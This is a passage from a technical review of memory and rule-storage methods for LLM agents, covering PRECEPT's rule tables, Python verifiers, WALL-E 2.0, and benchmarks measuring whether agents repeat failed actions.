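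Model strength explains some of the remaining difference. Storing guidance lowered Llama-4-Scout's score on ALFWorld by 28 points but lowered the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's by only 3.3, and the weaker model in IBM's study did best with a selection of the guidelines. Repeated consolidation can still hurt a strong model, since GPT-5.5 finished below its baseline after 400 updates. The effect also depends on more than the model. Gemma-4-31B gained almost nothing from its guidelines in IBM's study, while stored lessons raised its success on ALFWorld from 72.7% to 92.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

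Verified outcomes are a less likely explanation. IBM's lessons included the benchmark's results, but Wang and colleagues' agents also stored the outcome of each attempt, and Zhang and colleagues supplied correct solutions, so a correct record evidently doesn't stop a model from drawing too broad a lesson.

### Remedies and their results

Several systems try to keep the benefits of written lessons while limiting the damage. In one, GPT-5.5 screens each lesson that Qwen3-Coder-Next writes before the system stores it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes another, which protects certain lessons from later edits. The table lists these systems alongside WikiTrace and Tang and colleagues' system, which tests each lesson before storing it.

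| Remedy | Source | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source trajectories | Lee and colleagues | The same lessons without links | Average score of 90.2 against 87.0 |
| Tests before storage | Tang and colleagues | The same system without tests on lookalike tasks | 3.6% of stored lessons harmful, against 10.6% |
| Filtering by a stronger model | Wang and colleagues | Unfiltered lessons | 46.0% success on WebShop, against 38.7% |
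| Protected rules | Tablan and colleagues | No memory of earlier attempts | 17.0% success on banking tasks, against 6.4% |

The first three rows measure the effect of the remedy itself. The last row measures the effect of a whole memory system, so its larger gain doesn't show that protecting rules works better than the other remedies.

WikiTrace never removes a lesson, so its memory can contain contradictions. The agent has to resolve them by following links from the lessons to the trajectories they came from. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful trajectory, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

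The links were most useful when an action had failed or the agent doubted a lesson. In runs where the agent opened a source for one of these reasons, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent without links, compared with 3.7 points higher when it opened one with nothing wrong. The agent chose when to look, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the same lessons without links. It also puts every lesson in the first prompt, which will stop working once the memory grows too large.

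**Tests before storage.** In one run, Tang and colleagues' system considered 380 lessons and stored 104. Another 101 helped enough on similar tasks to pass that part of the test, but the system rejected them because they did harm elsewhere. These 101 failed on 22.8% of the lookalike tasks, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. A system that tested only for improvement on similar tasks would have stored them too.

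Replacing the tests with a language model's judgement lowered the average completion rate on AppWorld from 78.8% to 74.1%. Dropping only the lookalike tests lowered it less, to 75.8%. The tests take a lot of computation, however, because by default the system compares the agent's results with and without each lesson on 40 test cases. The overall rate of harmful lessons was 3.6%, but the paper's breakdown by benchmark includes rates as high as 13.1%, perhaps because it counts lessons that the full tests would reject.

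The filter in Wang and colleagues' experiment needs no test cases, but its benefit depended on what else the agent had. When they added the filtered lessons to Anti-Persistence, success on WebShop fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that passes a stronger model's filter can evidently still be worse than guidance written for the task.

Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and tested the company's own product, Spark. Their agent served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After a failed attempt, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "WHEN this situation, THEN these actions", with a title that began "VERIFIED RULE". A code check rejected any rule that left out an important value, such as a product name or an amount.

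The agent's instructions forbade it to contradict such a rule, weaken it or add exceptions to it. They allowed a merge only when two situations looked alike but needed different actions. The agent could then write a single rule with two branches, as long as it copied both actions unchanged. In the shipping example, the merged rule would keep Hamburg for hazardous goods and Antwerp for refrigerated ones.

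Mistral Large attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Its success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received the corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Much of this gain may come from remembering answers, since the agents saw the solution to a failed task before trying it again. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test the same memory without the protection.

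Protecting a rule's wording doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the rule or follow it. After solving a task once, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time when it had learned from corrections, compared with 88% when it had learned from verdicts alone, perhaps because the tasks it could solve from verdicts were easier. In a rule marked "verified", only the actions have been verified. The model writes the condition itself, and an overly broad condition gets the same protection as a correct action.

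Protecting rules becomes a problem if the bank changes its policy, because the agent's instructions still forbid it to weaken the old rule. Spark has background programs that prune old lessons and resolve conflicts, but the experiment never included a policy change. Deleting outdated rules is also risky, since the old conditions may return. Cui and colleagues call this tradeoff the retention-forgetting dilemma.

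Their system keeps a log for each rule that records when the rule helped or hurt and under what conditions, and it only adds to this log. Once the real outcome is known, a model compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules. If evidence against a rule accumulates, the same model removes the rule from the prompt but keeps it in storage with its log. The system can then avoid proposing the rule again, or reconsider it if the earlier conditions return. Other systems use simpler signals. According to Jayaram and colleagues, Anthropic's memory feature for its managed agents, called "dreaming", resolves contradictions in favour of the newest value, which works only if that value is correct.

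Any such system needs to know which lesson was responsible for a result. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, propose rerunning the task without one lesson at a time:

contribution of lesson i = result with all retrieved lessons − result without lesson i

Each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the contribution is 1, 0 or −1. A small trained model uses these scores to predict how useful a lesson will be on a particular task and how uncertain that prediction is. A lesson that worked once should then count for less than one that worked 97 times out of 100. The method needs an extra run for every lesson, and the results of a single pair of runs can differ by luck.

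Cui and colleagues tested their system on stock forecasts, where old patterns often stop working. The agent looked at 20-day price charts for five large technology companies and predicted the next five days. It learned from 2013–2016 data, and the researchers tested it on 2017 data. They report that accumulated rules made the forecasts worse than having no rules if the system didn't manage the rules, and much better if it did. But the rules stayed fixed during the test year, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would retire a rule in time when the market changed, or bring it back when the old conditions returned.

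## How structured rule stores work

Every time a model rewrites its own lessons, it can drop a condition or merge two lessons that should stay separate. In a structured rule store, ordinary code maintains the rules and changes them only in ways the designer has specified. Some stores are tables that pair conditions with actions, as in PRECEPT, the March 2026 system behind the shipping example. Others are collections of small programs that check an action before the agent takes it.

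### Looking up a rule

PRECEPT first looks in its hash table for the situation's exact key, such as EXPRESS+HAZMAT+PORT-503. The lookup takes about the same time with ten rules as with ten thousand, and a situation with ten codes is no harder to match than one with a single code.

When the key is missing, PRECEPT runs two looser searches. One compares embeddings, as ExpeL does when it looks for similar successes. The other compares the codes themselves by their Jaccard similarity:

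similarity = (number of codes in both sets) / (number of codes in either set)

An order with only HAZMAT and PORT-503 shares two codes with the Hamburg rule, out of three in total, so the similarity is 2/3. A rule stored under COLD+HAZMAT+PORT-503 would also score 2/3, even if it named a different port. The measure gives every code the same weight, whether or not it matters to the choice of port. If neither search helps, the language model picks an option itself, and software discards any pick not on the list of valid options.

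So only the first lookup is exact. Both fallback searches can return a rule that only partly fits the situation, which is also a risk with prose lessons.

### Combining rules by priority

PRECEPT has an optional mode that combines rules learned for single conditions. Shahmansoori sorted the condition codes into three tiers. Safety codes such as SAFE rank highest, followed by compliance codes, which include regions such as ASIA, and then preferences such as FAST. When an order has several codes and the store has a rule for each of them, PRECEPT's software selects the action from the rule in the highest tier.

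Suppose the agent has learned Hamburg for SAFE, Singapore for ASIA and Rotterdam for FAST. An order with all three codes goes to Hamburg. The program does not search for a port that satisfies all three conditions, so the answer is right only if safety really overrides the destination. Shahmansoori explicitly assumes that the method's tiers match the true priorities of the task.

With N single-condition rules, this mode can produce an answer for 2ᴺ − 1 combinations of conditions, or 255 for the eight codes in the shipping tests, though some of those answers may be wrong. When two codes share a tier, as in nine of the 28 pairs of shipping codes, the scaffold puts both rules in the prompt and the language model has to reconcile them.

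### One rule from creation to deletion

When the retry through Hamburg works, PRECEPT stores the rule with a confidence of 1. Each later failure halves the confidence, and each success adds 0.25, up to 1. PRECEPT deletes the rule after two failures in a row. The table shows what happens to the Hamburg rule in an invented history in which the agent never finds another port that works.

| Event | Confidence | Failures in a row | Result |
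|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg works on a retry | 1 | 0 | Code stores the rule |
| Hamburg works again | 1 | 0 | The rule stays |
| Hamburg turns a shipment away | 0.5 | 1 | The rule stays |
| Hamburg works | 0.75 | 0 | The rule stays |
| Hamburg closes and the booking fails | 0.375 | 1 | The rule stays |
| The next booking fails | 0.1875 | 2 | Code deletes the rule |

The published algorithm deletes a rule after two failures in a row, regardless of its confidence value. A rule that worked every other time would therefore stay in the table indefinitely. A good rule can also be deleted through bad luck. If a correct action fails by chance 10% of the time, two failures in a row occur after 110 uses on average, or after 30 if it fails 20% of the time.

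The agent often finds another port that works. The table holds one action per key, so if Hamburg fails and Antwerp works, Antwerp replaces Hamburg after one failure instead of two. The two-failure limit therefore matters mostly when every retry fails. This fits Shahmansoori's results from a test where the correct answers changed after training. The agent eventually solved 72.7% of shipping tasks at the first encounter, and at the second it solved the same 72.7% on the first try.

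PRECEPT deletes rules permanently, so it would have to learn the Hamburg rule again if the port reopened, whereas Cui and colleagues' system keeps a retired rule in storage with its log. PRECEPT also rebuilds the list of rules in the agent's prompt from the table, and Shahmansoori argues that a deleted rule therefore disappears from the agent's instructions too. But the rule may survive there, because a language model sometimes rewrites the agent's general instructions and can draw on the learned rules. If it includes the Hamburg rule, deleting the table entry won't remove the rule from those instructions. This resembles the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a deleted lesson survives in something derived from it.

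Shahmansoori also gives a formula for how long an outdated rule lasts. If the agent detects a failure with probability d, and deletion takes θ failures, then

probability that the rule survives θ uses ≤ (1 − d)^θ

With θ = 2 and an assumed d of 0.95 for PRECEPT, this is 0.05², or 0.25%. For verbal memory, Shahmansoori assumes d = 0.6 and gets 16%, which is 64 times as high. But (1 − d)² is the probability that the agent misses both failures, and the algorithm deletes a rule only if the agent detects both, so the rule's chance of survival should be 1 − d². That is 9.75% for PRECEPT and 64% for verbal memory, a ratio of about 6.6, which still depends on two detection rates that nobody measured.

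### The formula for partial matches

The theoretical case for exact lookup rests on another formula. Suppose an agent with verbal memory must match a lesson to a situation with N conditions, and interprets each condition correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all of them right with probability pᴺ and all of them wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In the remaining cases it matches some conditions and misses others:

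partial-match error = 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

Shahmansoori uses p = 0.75 as an illustration:

| Conditions (N) | All right | All wrong | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | about 0% | 94.4% |

In the first row, the agent misreads its one condition a quarter of the time, but the partial-match error is zero because the formula leaves out cases where the agent gets everything wrong. Shahmansoori leaves them out because they are less dangerous than partial matches, where the agent may confidently apply a rule that fits only half the situation. The formula therefore doesn't measure the total error rate, and its result can fall as the agent gets worse. With two conditions, an agent that reads each one correctly only 10% of the time has a partial-match error of 18%, about half that of an agent at 75%.

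Both the value of p and the independence of the readings are assumptions. A model reads the whole order at once, so if it correctly identifies a shipment as urgent, it has probably also identified it as hazardous. Errors can also cluster, as when the model misreads the whole document. Shahmansoori acknowledges both possibilities. With five conditions, p = 0.75 would give a 23.7% chance of reading all of them correctly, yet the version of ExpeL in the PRECEPT tests chose the right action on its first try 90% of the time in two of three domains. Either p was much higher than 0.75 or the agent could often find the answer without matching every code.

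The estimate that PRECEPT is 22.6 times as effective as verbal memory at ten conditions has the same weakness. It combines p = 0.75 with starting values of 0.85 for PRECEPT and 0.50 for verbal memory, which Shahmansoori also chose for illustration. Those starting values give PRECEPT a 1.7-fold advantage before the number of conditions has any effect.

For PRECEPT, Shahmansoori reports a partial-match error of 0%. This is true by construction for exact lookups, because a hash table can't return a rule whose key differs by even one code. It doesn't apply to the two fallback searches, which are designed to find partial matches. The figure also assumes that the codes are correct. If a program had to extract ten codes from a written message and got each one right 75% of the time, it would build the correct key only 5.6% of the time, the same rate at which the verbal agent reads all ten conditions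 correctly. The consequences would usually be milder, because most wrong keys match nothing and the agent would only lose the benefit of the lesson, but a wrong key can also match a different rule, which the agent would then retrieve.

### Rules as executable checks

A small program can cover many combinations of conditions, while a table entry covers only one, because the program can test for something general, such as whether the agent is already holding an object. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a memory of such programs for agents running on GPT-4o. The agent first attempted 50 training tasks. Code then sorted every action by whether the environment had accepted it. In ALFWorld, for instance, the reply "Nothing happens." marks a rejected action.

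A language model compares the rejected actions with the accepted ones and writes rules in ordinary language about when an action will fail. It then turns each rule into a Python function, called a verifier. The verifier takes the current situation and a proposed action, and returns a verdict, an error message and a suggestion.

The next steps use ordinary code, without a model. The code runs every verifier on all the recorded actions and discards any that would have blocked even one successful action. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the verifier that catches the most failed actions not yet caught, stopping when no verifier would catch another. TextCraft, the third environment in the table, is a text game about crafting items from recipes.

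| | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted actions | 644 | 190 | 497 |
| Rejected actions | 159 | 50 | 219 |
| Verifiers written | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Verifiers that passed the test | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Verifiers kept | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the 17 ALFWorld verifiers would have blocked actions that had worked, so the model writes false rules in code as well as in prose. Unlike a prose rule, a verifier can be run against hundreds of past actions in moments to check it. However, a verifier that wrongly forbade putting anything in a safe would still pass this test if no training attempt had put something in one.

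The verifiers that were kept are simple. In ALFWorld they mostly check whether the agent's hand is free and whether it is at the right place. The two for WebShop check that the current page allows a search and that the button the agent is trying to click is on the page. They catch only actions that the environment would reject, so they don't catch an agent buying the wrong shoes, which is a legal action.

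When a verifier rejects an action, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. If the verifier rejects the last try too, the agent carries it out anyway, so the rules are not strictly enforced. This may partly explain why the environment still rejected 11.8% of the full system's actions on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks. Some of those rejections must also come from failures that no verifier covers.

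The full system also stores step-by-step plans from past successes in a second memory. With both memories, it solved 94.8% of the tasks. Without the verifiers, it solved 85.8%, and the share of rejected actions rose to 26.3%. An agent with neither memory had only 16.7% of its actions rejected, so the plans alone seem to have led the agent to try more impossible actions. The verifiers therefore seem especially useful when combined with the plans.

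Wen and colleagues also compared verifiers with rules written into the prompt, using 50 ALFWorld tasks and keeping the plans in every condition:

| How the agent received the rules | Tasks solved | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88% | 21.6% |
| Text in the prompt | 84% | 12.1% |
| Verifiers | 94% | 11.0% |
| Both | 92% | 4.7% |

Rules in the prompt prevented nearly as many rejected actions as verifiers did, but the agent solved fewer tasks with prompt rules. Wen and colleagues suggest that these rules made the agent too cautious. Each task is worth two points, so the agent solved two fewer tasks with prompt rules and three more with verifiers than it did with no rules. The five-task gap between the two formats is suggestive, but it comes from a single small sample.

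### Pruning a set of rules

The method of turning written rules into code and keeping a small selection of them comes from earlier work. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct a language model's predictions about whether an agent's action will succeed. Before the agent acts, the code rules check the prediction and override it if it conflicts with them. Under one rule, for example, making an item fails unless a table is nearby. If the corrected prediction is failure, the agent receives an explanation and chooses again.

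The model writes the rules from records of earlier play. It also builds a graph of requirements, such as how many units of a material an item needs, and a map of where the agent has seen things. It translates all of this into Python. Code then keeps the rules that together correct the largest number of wrong predictions.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system in Mars, a survival game similar to Minecraft whose designers can change the rules of the world. In one version, cows shoot arrows at the player. The reward is mainly a count of achievements.

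| Rules in use | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Best one | 4.3 |
| Best three | 5.7 |
| Best five | 6.2 |
| All six that survived pruning | 6.7 |
| All rules, without pruning | 1.5 |

The agent did much worse with the unpruned set than with no rules, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to noisy and conflicting rules. Since the code overrides the model's predictions, one false rule can block a necessary action, whereas a model can ignore a false sentence in its prompt.

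*WALL-E 2.0* prunes rules less strictly than Wen and colleagues filter verifiers. It rewards rules for correcting wrong predictions but doesn't penalize them for making correct predictions wrong. A rule that fixes ten errors and causes three could therefore survive, but Wen and colleagues would reject it if it blocked a single successful action.

The paper also compares two places to apply the rules. The average reward was 5.5 when the agent itself used them, 6.7 when they corrected the predictions, and 6.3 when they were used in both places. These results may not show that the same rules work better in code than in a prompt, because the reward of 5.5 and the accompanying score of 7.4% are identical to the averages that the paper lists for IfR, an earlier system that writes its own rules in prose. If the figures are IfR's, the two conditions differed in their rules as well as in where the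 rules were applied.

On ALFWorld, the full system solved 98% of tasks, compared with 95% using only the action rules and 88% using only the graph and map. Most of the benefit there came from the rules.

### Structured rules that only the model applies

A rule can have a fixed form even if no code applies it. In *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model reflects on each failed attempt and condenses the reflection into short rules that resemble logical statements. The scaffold puts the relevant rules in the prompt, but no code checks whether they are true, and the agent can ignore them.

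The system does enforce a "hard admissibility check", which rejects any action outside a set of allowed actions. According to the method section, the environment or the user defines this set. The introduction, however, describes the check as one against stored constraints, which could suggest that the agent enforces what it has learned.

The researchers trained a Qwen3-32B agent for five rounds on 60 ALFWorld tasks, then gave it one attempt at each of 74 others. It solved 87.8% with the learned rules and 91.4% with the check added. Ordinary Reflexion solved 86.9% after six rounds of attempts on the test tasks themselves. Matching that in one attempt is good evidence that the rules carry over to new tasks. The 3.6 points gained from the check, fewer than three tasks, come from constraints the agent did not learn. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person approve any learned rule before code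 enforces it.

### What people and language models still do

All four systems leave important work to people, to language models or to both:

| System | People supply | A language model does | Code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECEPT | Condition codes and priority tiers | Handles cases with no match and rules that tie | Stores, finds and deletes rules |
| Wen and colleagues | A format for describing each environment | Writes rules and their Python versions | Tests, selects and runs verifiers |
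| Zhou and colleagues | A format for describing each environment | Writes rules and predicts outcomes | Prunes rules and overrides predictions |
| Wu and colleagues | Allowed actions, unless the environment defines them | Writes and follows the learned rules | Blocks actions that are not allowed |

PRECEPT is the only one of these systems in which no model writes the rules. This protects it from invented explanations, but its rules can still be false. A single success creates a rule, so an action that worked by luck becomes the stored answer for its key. Software faults can also corrupt the table. In one experiment, some of PRECEPT's rules were wrong because several training tasks ran at once and interfered as they saved their results.

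PRECEPT doesn't need a model to write rules, partly because people have already done the hardest part, choosing the codes. In a new field, somebody would have to decide in advance which conditions matter, such as port closures and cargo types. If a language model chose the codes or assigned them to incoming messages, it could give one condition two names or give two conditions the same name. The table would then split one lesson across two keys or mix lessons from different situations under one key.

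The two systems with Python rules similarly need code that tracks the state of the environment. Wen and colleagues wrote separate code for each environment to record details such as the object in the agent's hand, the visible buttons or the available ingredients. A verifier can test only what this code records. If the code did not record whether a cupboard was locked, the model could not write a correct rule about locked cupboards, however many failures it saw.

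### Exact keys and new situations

As with the earlier order that lacked express service, exact lookup finds nothing when a single code differs. Four more invented orders show when the Hamburg rule is found and when it would help:

| New order | Exact lookup | Would Hamburg work? |
|---|---|---|
| Same codes as before | Finds the rule | Yes |
| Same codes plus GIFT-WRAP | Finds nothing | Yes |
| Same situation, but the port now reports CLOSED-12 | Finds nothing | Yes |
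| Same codes, but the cargo is too heavy for Hamburg's crane | Finds the rule | No |

In the second and third rows, the store does not return a lesson that a language model would probably apply if it read it in a prose note. Irrelevant codes are a particular problem because each one that may or may not be present doubles the number of keys, and the agent has to learn the same answer again for each key. In Shahmansoori's training scheme, the number of training attempts grows in proportion to the number of keys. At three attempts per key, 1,000 keys would take 3,000 attempts, but the largest experiment had 17 keys.

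The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which the keys match exactly but the situations differ in a way that no code records. Adding a code for weight would fix this case but would add more keys to learn.

Verifiers reduce the problem because one general condition covers objects and places the agent has never seen. But they mostly rule actions out and leave the model to find one that works. They can also be too specific to the world that produced them. When the designers of Mars changed one aspect of the game, *WALL-E 2.0* had a higher average reward than IfR, which uses prose rules, in every case. When they changed two aspects, IfR had the higher average in all three cases, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules are fitted to particular mechanics and can't capture more complex ones.

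The effect is clearer in agents that plan entirely by formal logic. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested NESYC, which gives a formal description of a household to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach the goal if the description is correct. In simple, unchanging homes, NESYC succeeded on 90.1% of tasks, compared with 65.8% for ISR-LLM, in which a model writes the plan and a program checks its logic. When the researchers kept introducing objects and properties that the tasks required, NESYC fell to 56.3% and ISR-LLM only to 58.1%. The planner's logic was still sound, but the description no longer covered everything the agent needed.

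Zhan and colleagues' own system updates its formal description as the agent acts. If the agent tries to lift an object and fails, for example, a model records that the object can't be lifted. With these updates, the success rate was 87.6% in the changing homes and 88.2% in unchanging ones. However, about 3.7% of the facts that the model added to the store or changed were false, and without the feedback from checking and carrying out plans, the share was 9.9%.

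## Whether agents stop repeating a mistake

A stored lesson, in prose or in code, is supposed to keep the agent from making the same mistake again. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as the same mistake. Suppose the shipping agent has just failed to book Rotterdam because the port is closed. Any of these later events could be called a repeat:

| What happens again | In the shipping example | How to measure it |
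|---|---|---|
| An identical action | The agent books Rotterdam again for the same order | Failed actions that copy an earlier failed action, as a share of all failed actions |
| A kind of error, on a new task | For another order, it books Le Havre without checking whether that port is open | Cases in which the agent avoids the error, as a share of cases in which it could make it |
| Failure on the same task | It finds an open port, but the shipment fails because a customs form is missing | Earlier failures that the agent solves on every later encounter, as a share of all earlier failures |

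An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an agent that tries every closed port on the coast once never repeats an action, but it keeps making the same kind of error. None of these measures counts repeated reflections, which Dixit and colleagues used to identify "frozen" memories.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Most scaffolds add a failed tool call and its error message to the prompt, on the assumption that the model will then try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test environment is a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced an error such as a missing argument, and measured how probable each model found the faulty call before and after seeing it fail:

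corrective gain = ln P(faulty call, before the failure) − ln P(faulty call, after the failure)

If the probability fell from 10% to 2%, the gain would be ln 0.10 − ln 0.02 = 1.61. The average gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the record of the failure made the faulty call more likely. Each token (a word or part of a word) of the call became about 2.8 times as probable.

Gumaan also compared the probability the models gave the failed call with the probabilities of three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share rose from 6% to 54%. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, the models repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other models never repeated the call exactly.

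Agents seem to repeat a failed call because they copy it from the prompt. When Gumaan replaced the error message with the neutral reply "Call recorded.", 83% of the effect remained. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had no measurable effect. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. In the table, an attempt ends in a loop if the agent uses all its steps and has repeated an action.

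| What the scaffold did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Exact repeats among failed calls | Attempts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept the call, but banned the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
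| Replaced the call and banned it | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step gave the worst results because it restored the prompt that had led to the failure. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same call. An agent that samples its output would vary its calls more. Reflexion also clears the failed attempt, but it puts a reflection in the next prompt, so the model doesn't start from the same text.

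The evidence on the written instruction is inconclusive. On matched tasks, the instruction changed the repeat rate by −17 points (95% interval −44 to +12). The overall rates in the table differ by only 7 points, perhaps because the matched comparison weights the tasks differently. Gumaan concludes that a prohibition in words does not remedy repetition, but the interval also allows for a large reduction. Replacing the call with a description changed the rate by −14 points (interval −32 to +2), which Gumaan counts as a reduction. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't justify treating the two results so differently.

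The instruction did raise the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 of 24, a gain with an interval of 4 to 33 percentage points. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, but the agent may have become more careful in general.

Larger models seem to make better use of feedback. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct their own wrong answers to maths and programming problems and asked them to try again. They counted a new answer as a repeat if it gave the same wrong final result or the same failing test output. The models repeated 62.8% of their wrong answers without feedback and 35.9% with feedback on the answer.

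In five of six comparisons, the models repeated themselves less when they saw only the feedback and not their old answer, which suggests that the old answer influenced the new one. But hiding the old answer also lowered the share of problems they eventually solved. Keeping a previous attempt in the prompt can apparently be worthwhile even if it causes some repeats, because the model can correct part of it instead of starting over.

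Gumaan found that the copying effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore doesn't treat 37.6 billion as a prediction, and the experiments can't show how often a frontier model would repeat a failed call.

### What a ban on repeats achieves

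Under Gumaan's ban, once the model has written all but the last token of a call that failed before, code prevents it from writing that token. The model can still begin a call the same way, which matters because the corrected call often differs only near the end.

The ban reduced exact repeats from 31% to 8%, with an interval of −38 to −10 points for the change, but the agent solved no more tasks than before. The remaining repeats occurred in three of the 24 attempts, and none were valid calls. Some, for example, were text that had hit the length limit. The ban would also miss a repeat if the same visible text came from a different sequence of tokens, which can happen.

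A model could also avoid the ban by rewording its call, so Gumaan calculated a canonical repeat rate, for which code first parses each call and puts its named arguments in a standard order. An invented example, based on one of the office tasks, shows what each rate counts. The call `write_file(path='report.md', content=str(54.68))` fails because the tool accepts only plain values.

| Next call | Exact repeat? | Canonical repeat? |
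|---|---|---|
| `write_file(path='report.md', content=str(54.68))` | Yes | Yes |
| `write_file(content=str(54.68), path='report.md')` | No | Yes |
| `write_file(path='report.md', content=str(54.68), error='syntax')` | No | No |
| `write_file(path='report.md', content='54.68')` | No | No |

Only the last call fixes the error. The third makes the original mistake again, but neither rate counts it as a repeat.

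This happened in Gumaan's tests, where the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. Without the ban, it made the same faulty call five times in a row. With the ban, it kept the fault but added an argument containing pieces of the error message, and every call still failed. The canonical rate equalled the exact rate in all six conditions, so the agent wasn't just reordering arguments. But the example shows that 8% understates how often it made essentially the same mistake.

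Banning repeats also doesn't fix the agent's other weaknesses. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote a sentence, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, instead of a call.

PRECEPT's list of failed options is harder to get around because Shahmansoori's code compares the chosen option, such as a port, instead of a string of tokens. If the program recognises the choice as Rotterdam, the agent can't pass the check by describing Rotterdam differently. The code can therefore guarantee that the agent doesn't repeat a listed option under the same key, however the model behaves, but it can't guarantee this for an order with a different key.

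Avoiding past mistakes also does not guarantee that the agent finds an action that works. Suppose one of five ports accepts the cargo and the agent guesses at random. It needs three bookings on average if it has a list of failed ports, and five if it doesn't. Such a list would help far less at a computer terminal, where the agent can type endless variations of a wrong command without repeating one exactly.

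A list can also rule out the right action. Suppose the correct port turns away 10% of bookings at random. With a permanent list, the agent has a 10% chance of ruling out that port after one booking, then trying the other four without success. An agent without a list would eventually try the correct port again. A permanent list would also keep excluding Rotterdam after it reopens. A list that expires, or that requires two failures, avoids some of these errors but allows some repeated mistakes.

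### Making the same kind of error on another task

Testing whether an agent avoids a kind of error is hard because the agent may never reach a situation where it could make that error. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using recorded attempts. It distinguishes a failure mode, such as moving in a loop, from a failure instance, such as walking back and forth between the yard and the office in one game.

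In each test, the agent first learns from one or more recorded attempts, one of which contains a certain failure mode. It then takes over another recorded attempt just before the same failure mode occurred. The failure avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent avoids that failure. The researchers also report a failure repeat count, the average number of times the failure recurs after the agent takes over:

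| Memory design | Jericho, Qwen3-32B | Jericho, GPT-4.1 | ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 1.74 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| RAG (retrieves similar attempts) | 4.41 | 1.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| ReMem (reasons about which memories to keep) | 3.25 | 1.96 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| MemRL (retrieves memories by their estimated value) | 4.72 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Reflexion | 1.89 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
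| EvoTest (stores attempts and rewrites the prompt) | 1.91 | 2.32 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AutoSkill (stores written skills) | 1.99 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Jericho is a collection of text adventure games. Reflexion and AutoSkill reduced repeats in three of the four columns, but with GPT-4.1 on ALFWorld every memory design had more repeats than the agent without memory. AutoSkill's increase, from 0.28 to 0.30, is too small to mean much.

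In the same ALFWorld tests, MemRL raised GPT-4.1's avoidance rate from 18.5% to 35.8%, even though the repeat count also rose. The two measures can't cover the same events. An agent that avoids the failure in 18.5% of tests makes it at least once in the other 81.5%, so the count should be at least 0.815 per test, but the reported count is 0.28. The count may leave out the first occurrence or require a closer match. If it leaves out the first occurrence, the agent with MemRL avoided the failure more often but repeated it more times in the tests where it occurred.

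The avoidance rate is approximate. Code checks whether the agent avoided the failure by comparing the environment's responses with the original ones. On 132 sample cases where a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed, the code matched their verdict 81.8% of the time. The researchers left out the 48 cases where the person and Claude disagreed, which were probably harder to judge.

Avoiding a known error also doesn't ensure success. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks on a grid, Qwen3-32B without memory succeeded 4.9% of the time and avoided the known error in 24.0% of tests. ReMem raised the success rate to 33.5% but avoided the error in only 14.6% of tests. RAG avoided the error most often, in 40.5% of tests, but succeeded only 8.9% of the time.

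Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as new experience accumulates. In the Jericho tests closest to the original failure, EvoTest's avoidance rate fell from 48.1% after learning from one attempt to 16.7% after learning from ten. But the rate for the agent without memory, which had nothing to forget, also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%. The later tests were therefore probably harder, or the samples were too small (8.3% fits one success in 12 tests). ReMem's rate stayed at about 36%, so some of the difference between designs may be real.

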